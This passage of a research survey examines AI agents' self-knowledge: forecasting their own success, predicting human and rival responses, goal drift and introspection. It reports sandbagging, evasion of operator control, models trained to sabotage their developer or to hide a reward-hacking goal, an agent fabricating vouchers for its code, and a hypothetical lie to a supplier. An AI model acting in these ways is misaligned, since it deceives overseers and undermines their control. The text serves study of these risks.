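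| Model | Actual success | Average forecast | Overconfidence | Brier score | Score with one forecast for all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.39 |

All three models made similar forecasts on average, and GLM-5.2's were closer to the truth mainly because it solved more tasks. Its forecasts were no more accurate than using the same number for every task. On a harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of solving one of the harder tasks, which GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

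GLM-5.2 had a clearer advantage in judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave the models 32 attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and had them pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt for 65% of tasks, compared with 54% for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing at random would have given 42%, and choosing perfectly 85%.

Rising ability may also explain why Anthropic's Claude Opus models went from overrating their own work to underrating it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a preliminary study, had agents recreate programs without seeing the original code and then rate their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50. But Claude Opus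 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both seem to have rated their own work at around 85, but Opus 5's real scores averaged 97 and Opus 4.8's averaged 65. Opus 5 therefore seems to look modest mostly because its work was better. This comparison is rough because the researchers asked the two models for their ratings in different ways. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed badly at recreating the programming language PHP, both gave themselves around 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

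As models improve, their overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks will shrink even if they always state the same probability of success, and it will return when the tasks get harder. A newer model shows better self-knowledge only if it is better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment improved in this way, but the three frontier models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on harder tasks performed close to chance.

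The newest models seem to know which tasks will take them longer. In the main part of their study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, but most were too high, and they were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. All three models had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median actual times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. Agents therefore overestimate how long they will take as well as how often they will succeed.

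Asking models for a probability may be part of the problem. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task requires predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. If this is right, models have some information about their limits that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### Training on calibrated forecasts

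Developers could reward a model for accurate forecasts directly. If the model states a probability c, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they can give it the reward

1 − (c − Y)²

When the true chance is p and the model states c, the average reward is 1 − p(1−p) − (c−p)², which is highest when c equals p. The model with a true chance of 35% would earn about 0.68 on average by stating 65%, and about 0.77 by stating 35%.

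In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used rewards of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks. At every step, the model stated its chance of eventually completing the task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC over the first three steps of each task rising by only 0.05 to 0.10. The model had mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

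In a simulated online shop, Hathidara compared this training with training that rewarded only the right actions. The model with no reward for its forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than before training. With each of six different forecasting rewards, it reached between 0.82 and 0.88. Some of that gain is easy to get, since the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80. Still, the comparison suggests that training a model to do a task does not automatically teach it to predict whether it will succeed.

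It is less clear how far such training carries over. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes training 12 models to produce random outcomes in the right proportions. The models improved on kinds of distribution they hadn't seen, but only some of the benefit carried over to other formats, and their arithmetic often got worse. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), frontier models without extra training were underconfident in their forecasts about scientific evidence, and training on scoring rules improved both calibration and discrimination. Because models can be underconfident as well as overconfident, telling a model to lower all its estimates would make some of them worse.

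Training will therefore probably close much of the calibration gap on tasks that resemble the training tasks and have results that a program can check. It will help less with plans that an agent rarely tries or whose results nobody records. An agent's forecasts can also go out of date, because its chance of success changes when it gets a new tool.

Rewarding an agent only for accurate forecasts also creates a bad incentive, because the agent could earn a perfect score by failing every task and always predicting failure. Hathidara rewards success as well, so this strategy does not benefit the agent. Agolli warns of a similar problem when developers reward an agent for agreement between its conclusions and its judgements of them, since the agent can reach agreement by making either the conclusions or the judgements worse.

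Agolli also argues that an agent should not automatically drop a conclusion because it judges its own reasoning faulty. Even if such judgements are usually right, they may be unreliable when they conflict with the rest of the agent's reasoning. Low confidence should lead to a further check. The AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.64 for bug-hunting reviewers support this advice, because an agent that discarded every patch with a low estimate would throw away many good ones.

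### Consequences for misuse and misalignment

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't rely on agents' own assessments of their work, especially when the stakes are high. Barkan and colleagues see a safety benefit in the same weakness. One failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that could foresee its failures would be more useful to a criminal. It would also be better at choosing when to evade its operators' control.

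Another example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions, believes it can solve 90%, and wants to score 45%. It tries its best on half the questions and deliberately answers the rest wrong. It expects to score 45% but gets 30%. Barkan and colleagues think evaluators would probably notice such large misses. They warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models and suggest testing forecasts on tasks where a model tries to slip harmful code past a monitor.

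Whether overconfidence makes an agent safer depends on what happens after it fails. Suppose an agent will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%, and it meets 20 targets where the true chance is 10%. An agent with accurate estimates attacks none. An overconfident one might attack all 20, succeed against two on average and do damage in some of the failed attempts. But if operators shut an agent down after its first failure, the overconfident agent will probably fail against the first target and be shut down, while the accurate one waits for a target where its chance is 90%.

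## Predicting how people and other agents will respond

An agent can know exactly what it is able to do and still fail because someone reacts unexpectedly. Suppose a shop agent pays a supplier $10 a unit and plans to get the price down to $9 by falsely claiming that a rival has offered that price. To predict the reply, the agent has to judge what the supplier knows, since the claim will fail if the supplier has heard that the rival is out of stock. It also has to judge what the supplier wants, which might be to keep the shop's business or to get rid of an unprofitable customer, and how well the supplier reasons, because a careful one will wonder why a shop with a real offer of $9 hasn't taken it. The reply also depends on what the supplier expects the agent to do. If the agent bluffed last month, the supplier may assume it is bluffing again.

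Because people remember, they are harder to predict than the warehouse gate in the theorem about world models. (The other party can also be a program. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted partly on beliefs about the software that scored their test.)

### What people will choose

In the simplest tests, a model predicts what people did in a situation it is not part of. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. It compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of $10 has an expected value of $8, so a person who only cared about expected value would prefer it to a certain $7. People often take the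 $7 because they tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely, though they tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely.

The researchers used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The table shows the results when the models wrote out their reasoning before predicting a participant's choice.

| Model | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
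| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The errors that Liu and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o expected participants to choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while people favoured it in about 74%. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the higher expected value. More capable models assumed that people were more rational. They also predicted people's choices better than the smallest model did, but that improvement had largely stopped by Llama 3 70B.

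Reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices for every model tested both with and without it, but it increased the average squared error for most of them. After reasoning, the models gave all-or-nothing predictions. If 60% of people choose the first gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than those it made for people, and closer to what people had done. So the model could predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so for people.

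People also make the mistake of assuming that others choose rationally. In a second experiment, models inferred a person's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's answers. Both sets of answers fitted that assumption. Raters who share the assumption are unlikely to correct it in a model, so developers would have to compare the model's predictions with what people actually did.

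Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, made that comparison much more broadly. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including the gambles, moral dilemmas and opinion surveys, and had 45 models predict what share of a group gave each answer. The score is

100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, even split))

where D is the distance between two sets of percentages (half the sum of the differences). Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives. A model that predicts 60% is 20 points away and an even split is 30 points away, so the model scores 33. If it predicts 40%, it scores −33. (In practice the researchers divide by the average distance for each dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would make the divisor zero.)

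The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with size in each model family. Hu and colleagues describe the relation as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. However, the results for Qwen 2.5 suggest that the gains may slow. The 3-billion-parameter model scored −12, the 32-billion model scored 24, and the 72-billion model scored 28. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters was about 35 points between the first two models, but only about 11 between the last two.

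Scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. So this kind of prediction improves with capability, and models released since 2025 would probably do better. Extended reasoning didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with it, slightly lower than without it.

Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agree but worsened them where people disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to models concentrating on fewer answers after this training. The minority's response can be the one that matters to an agent. If 95% of a shop's 1,000 customers would ignore an unauthorised charge of $1, the other 50 might still complain to the bank.

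Evidence on whether newer models still overrate people's rationality is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, across model families and sizes, models that reason before answering follow the rules of rational choice more consistently than other models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that people and models play standard games differently, and that the differences persist across model generations and ways of prompting. It proposes that models calculate what a rational player would do but leave out a correction that appears in human behaviour.

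A model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't, so neither paper shows that its predictions are wrong. But when Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the choices it predicted for a participant were about as rational as those it made in the participant's place. If models' choices and predictions are still similarly rational, better reasoning could make their predictions about people worse unless they also learn how people depart from rational choice.

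### How deeply others reason

In some games, the best move depends on how much thought the other players give to theirs. In one, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. That target can't be above 67, because the average can't be above 100, so nobody should guess more than 67. But if nobody does, the target can't be above 44. Repeating the argument brings every guess down to 0, and if everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing.

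Most people stop much earlier. Economists describe this with levels of reasoning, which *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out. A level-0 player guesses at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50. Each further level assumes that everyone else is one level below, so a level-k player guesses

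50 × (2/3)^k

which is about 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people's most common guesses are at levels 1 and 2.

Suppose nine people guess 15, 20, 22, 25, 30, 33, 35, 40 and 50, an average of 30. A model that expects perfect reasoners joins them and guesses 0. The average falls to 27, so the target, two-thirds of the average, is 18. The person who guessed 20 wins, and the model comes eighth out of ten. It would have won with a guess of 19. Its reasoning was valid, but it wrongly assumed that the other players would reason perfectly too.

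With only two players, the lower number always wins, as *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out. A player who guesses 0 therefore can't lose. The two-player game tests whether a player can follow this logic, while the larger game also tests whether they can predict other people.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and co-authors in which frontier models guessed about 18 and people guessed about 37. If people average 37, the target, two-thirds of the average, is about 25, so the models guessed too low but were much closer than a guess of 0. A guess of 18 would be right if the others averaged 27, which is close to the average for a group split evenly between levels 1 and 2. The models' guesses are consistent with somewhat overestimating how well people reason,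 but not with assuming that people reason perfectly.

That interpretation assumes that the models thought they were playing against people. Guessing lower would make sense against other models. It might also make sense against people who know they are playing models, because people expect models to be rational, as the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* indicates. If those people lower their guesses in response, a model has to predict that and lower its own guess.

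A model may also have read about the game. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) therefore uses a less famous one, for which a model is less likely to have memorised how people play. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 extra. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and each step down takes one more level of reasoning.

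Teo, an independent researcher, tested how reasoning depth changes with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In a working draft, he concludes that a model's size sets its level of reasoning, which stays the same as the game goes on. A model that gains levels will predict people better only until it passes the level that suits its opponents. If people average 37, a level-2 guess of 22 is about 2 points from the target, while a level-3 guess of 15 is 10 points away.

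His evidence that models don't learn during a game comes from a ten-round game. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token therefore loses the player 0.6 tokens but gains the group 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as they see others holding back. Contributions from Qwen models of every size stayed flat or rose. Telling the models that a round was the last didn't make them keep their tokens either, even though nobody could punish them afterwards.

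The flat contributions are weak evidence by themselves, because the models played in groups with other models. A model has no reason to expect lower contributions if none of the others gives less. Teo also mentions a 2026 benchmark of 25 models in 38 games, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round, so the failure to plan for the end may be specific to the models he used.

Frontier models seem to keep track of their opponents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to find programs that reproduce how people and models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The programs that matched frontier models had a substantially larger component for representing the opponent than those that matched people. This suggests that a capable model can use more of an opponent's history than a person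 does. However, an opponent's past moves reliably predict its future ones only while it has the same reasons to act as before.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models forecast each other's moves in a situation where those reasons could change. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

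On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and saw only a description of each. Payne gave the options values from −95 to 1,000 and measured forecast error in points on this scale.

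| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Average of actual move minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini expected less. Claude, the oldest of the three models, had little bias in either direction, so the comparison provides no evidence that newer models forecast better. But the models faced different opponents and scenarios, and Gemini played more of its games under a deadline, when opponents were more likely to change their behaviour.

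Scoring on this scale is more lenient for some mistakes than others, because all the conventional military and diplomatic options lie between 3 and 100, while the nuclear options are much further apart. A forecast of border raids (50) counts as within 50 points if the opponent launches an all-out conventional war (100), but a forecast of one nuclear attack on a military base (575) counts as a miss if the opponent launches several tactical strikes (725). The 66% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how well a simple rule would do, such as always expecting the opponent to repeat its last move.

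The worst failures came in games with a deadline. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and preparing to do it).

GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict how far it would escalate. In one 12-turn game, Claude needed a territorial lead of 5 to win outright and had 3.98 on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakness and forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 on the escalation scale). GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic attack (850) and won. In another game, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725). The forecast was 625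 points too low even before the simulation's rules for random accidents turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war.

In a third game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Payne sees the same mistake in several of the deadline games, where models identified warning signs but gave them too little weight and forecast restraint.

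The other models had learned how GPT-5.2 behaved when there was always another turn. Near a deadline, holding back meant certain defeat, so GPT-5.2 had much less to lose by escalating. Predicting this required working out GPT-5.2's incentives on the last turn, which its earlier moves didn't show. The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also described more extreme threats. In one, the prompt said that each model's survival required striking first.

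Models also erred by assuming that an opponent thinks as they do. Of Claude's moderately escalated actions, 70% went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately, to build trust while the stakes were low and then exploit it. Claude's written reasoning supports this interpretation, although such reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts. Opponents kept being misled even though they could see Claude's recent announcements and actions side by side.

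These forecasts don't test whether a model can predict reactions to its own behaviour, because both sides moved at once and neither could respond to the other's upcoming move. Opponents' responses to threats come closer to testing this. The models issued 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents backed down in only 4 of the 28 cases in which a model used nuclear weapons. In one game, GPT-5.2 predicted that a nuclear signal would show its resolve without provoking an immediate response, but Claude escalated at once. These rates alone don't show that the models misjudged their threats, because a model may make a threat without predicting that it will work.

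### Persuading people without forecasting them

Models are much better at influencing people than these failures might suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a person who argued for it.

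The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had picked the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

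The AI systems didn't need to understand their audience better to win these contests. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation, whether true or false, explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups. An AI system can persuade people in general by making many claims, without predicting how a particular person will respond. The AI also didn't have to work out this strategy itself, because the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, which earlier experiments had found effective.

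The limited AI did as well as the coached debaters, so it may have understood people no worse than they did. But models have clearly become more persuasive as they have become more capable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. If much of the improvement comes from producing more claims faster, it needn't involve better strategic judgement.

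The experiments also took place under unusually favourable conditions, because the participants had agreed to a conversation and the AI knew what to argue for. An agent that acts without being asked has to predict whether anyone will notice, how they will interpret what it did and whom they will tell. During AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 invented people to vouch for its code. It could write persuasive emails, but a maintainer still refused the change. METR has also found that agents model adversaries poorly.

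An agent that measured its influence on people only at the end of each conversation would greatly overestimate how long that influence lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Among participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. An agent whose plan depends on one opponent changing her mind has to know whether she will be among that 48%. Researchers could test this in the same experiments by having the model predict, before each conversation, how far the participant's opinion will move.

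## Knowing its own goals and behaviour

Whether an agent's plan works depends on what the agent does later, as well as on how other people respond. The AI agent Claudius planned to end discount codes in its shop, but within days it was offering them again.

### Given, stated and revealed goals

An agent's given goal is the one its operator instructs it to pursue. Its stated goal is the one it reports when asked, and its revealed goal is the one its behaviour serves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues call revealed goals "objectives". By their definition, a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. A model can have several objectives at once, even conflicting ones, and doesn't have to represent any of them internally.

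Suppose an investment fund tells an agent to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio.

| Given goal | Stated goal | Revealed goal | What has gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions | Emissions | Emissions | Nothing |
| Emissions | Profit | Profit | The agent departs from its instructions but describes itself correctly |
| Emissions | Emissions | Profit | The agent describes itself wrongly, out of ignorance or to hide its goal |
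| Emissions | Profit | Emissions | The agent follows its instructions but describes itself wrongly |

An agent that openly pursues profit is a problem for the fund, but it understands its own goal. An agent that says it is cutting emissions while it pursues profit has poor strategic judgement only if it believes what it says, because an agent that is lying may understand its goal too.

A revealed goal is also hard to identify, because nobody can observe an agent in every setting. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when Anthropic used them internally but generally not elsewhere. Someone who saw only the sessions outside internal use would infer the wrong goal, and so might the model if it had only a record of those sessions.

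### Whether a goal lasts through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a session starts, set the goal. Each step of the simulation covered one quarter and brought new prices, news and emails. Every stock was suited to either profit or low emissions, so the model couldn't pursue both with the same money. Some emails and news articles argued for the other goal, but none ordered the model to change goals.

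In a harder version, the agent had to start by pursuing profit and return to reducing emissions once the firm was large enough. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without these complications. If the share was 80% in that run and 60% in the test, the drift was 0.2. They also measured how many of the old, profitable stocks the agent failed to sell.

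Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs of the harder version, even after pursuing profit for 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. But the more capable models didn't always do better. When the prompt stated a profit goal only briefly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

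At the end of the harder runs, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of its runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The models that drifted more also reported a drifted goal more often, so their self-descriptions seem to have been roughly right. However, this comparison covers only four models and doesn't show that each agent's answer matched its conduct in that run. The agents could also read their past trades in their context, and someone else with the same record could have worked out the goal. Their answers are therefore no evidence of introspection, in which a model reports on its internal states by accessing them.

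Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking quarters with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, the agents drifted more the more nonsense there was. They concluded that agents tend to continue whatever pattern fills their context, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

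If so, an agent might also continue a pattern that another agent started. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same simulation. They measured drift in each quarter as

½ − ½ × (R − W) / T

where R is the money in stocks that serve the given goal, W is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and T is the total budget. With $70 million in the right stocks and $30 million in the wrong ones, drift is 0.3.

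Given the goal of profit, all the newer models kept to it for 30 quarters with almost no drift, despite the contrary messages. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, with that agent's messages and trades in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the given goal.

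In the longest version, where the inherited history began with 32 quarters of reducing emissions, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Their portfolios therefore served both goals, even though the prompt explicitly required the whole budget, including existing stocks, to serve the current one.

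Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to emissions without messaging the agent about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit without extended reasoning, but usually switched with it. This is evidence that the same model can follow its given goal better when it thinks for longer. The result may not apply to every kind of work, since preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

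### Asking a model about a habit it has learned

A model's statement that its goal is to be helpful may only repeat what people have written about AI assistants, so it could be true even if the model has learned nothing about itself. To rule out such repetition, researchers can train a model to have a habit that no existing text attributes to it, then ask the model about that habit.

In 2025, Betley and co-authors trained models to have one of three habits. One model learned to choose risky gambles over safe rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. A third learned to play a game in which it had to get a person to say a secret word without saying the word itself or letting the person guess it. The training examples showed the behaviour but never described it. Afterwards the researchers asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" *Minimal and Mechanistic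 Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on open-weight models.

With a very small change to a single layer, the gambling model described its habit correctly in every answer, and the coding model did so in 85% of answers. In the word game, the rates were 66% for one secret word and 56% for another. Changing all the layers gave similar results for gambling and code, and somewhat better results for the game.

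These answers can't come from general text about AI, which would more likely lead a model to say that its code is secure. But the model may not need to observe its own behaviour to give them. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to the model's activations, without the training, made it describe itself as having the habit about as often as the training did. A direction that makes a model favour risky options could also make it favour the word "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour.

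Bozoukov and colleagues also checked whether the models had gained a general ability to describe themselves. The directions for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When they added the gambling direction to a model and asked about its code, it gave the trained answer only about a fifth of the time. They suggest that each habit comes with its own persona, which includes a matching self-description. If they are right, a model could describe one of its habits accurately without being able to describe another.

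### Predicting its own answers better than an outsider can

A model might also infer its own habits from its training examples, as anyone else who had seen them could. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared each model with another model trained on the same kind of examples.

Researchers gave a model a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate session, they asked it what the second letter of its answer would be. Because they asked for a letter, the model couldn't succeed by just continuing the list. In other questions, they asked whether it would give an even number, or whether it would pick the option that brought more wealth. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

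The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

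Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being a better predictor in general. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained GPT-4o to answer like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it any new questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If it had memorised facts about itself, it should have kept describing the old behaviour.

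Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the letter. This would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a main character in their story. Both answers depend on a long text that the model would have to compose in advance.

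Models sometimes give up a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted whether it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy, so Llama had no advantage over an outsider. The agent Claudius needed to make this kind of prediction to know whether it would keep to its discount policy.

These models are old. Before the training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour only about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even after training, GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage over outsiders of 0.8 percentage points. That fits the idea that self-prediction improves with capability, but three or four models are too few to establish it.

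### Planting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Binder and colleagues observed only what the models wrote, so their evidence that models can access their own internal states is indirect. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the internal states of Anthropic's models and asked them about the change. The models could not have learned the correct answer from any text or training example.

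To find the activations for a concept such as "bread", the researcher recorded a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought and then identified the concept, because a model that names the concept first could be inferring the injection from its own text.

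At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The publicly released models reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its successes.

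Most attempts still failed. When Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injection had affected its answer, but it didn't report this. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. An agent whose goal shifts during a task usually won't have anyone telling it what to check for.

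Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable of the nine models and did best. But among the other seven, capability did not strongly affect success. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often did better than the public versions, and models without any such later training had no success once false alarms were subtracted. So the evidence that introspection grows with capability comes mostly from two closely related models, and their kind of training may explain part of their success. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of test to look for the internal processes behind the models' reports.

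Noticing the concept of bread is also far from knowing one's goals. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer, because it tests whether a model knows what it meant to do. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to judge whether a reply was its own partly by checking what it had represented beforehand.

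An agent that did this with its whole history could discount choices it hadn't made. But many agents in Menon and colleagues' tests continued another model's trades, so they either lacked this ability or didn't use it.

### A hidden goal and the auditors who looked for it

All these tests assume that a model will say what it knows. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a goal and conceal it. The goal concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first had Haiku read invented documents that described 52 errors reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.

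The model then exploited the other five, along with new errors it read about in news articles during a conversation. Its behaviour therefore revealed a goal of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, not just a list of learned habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this goal.

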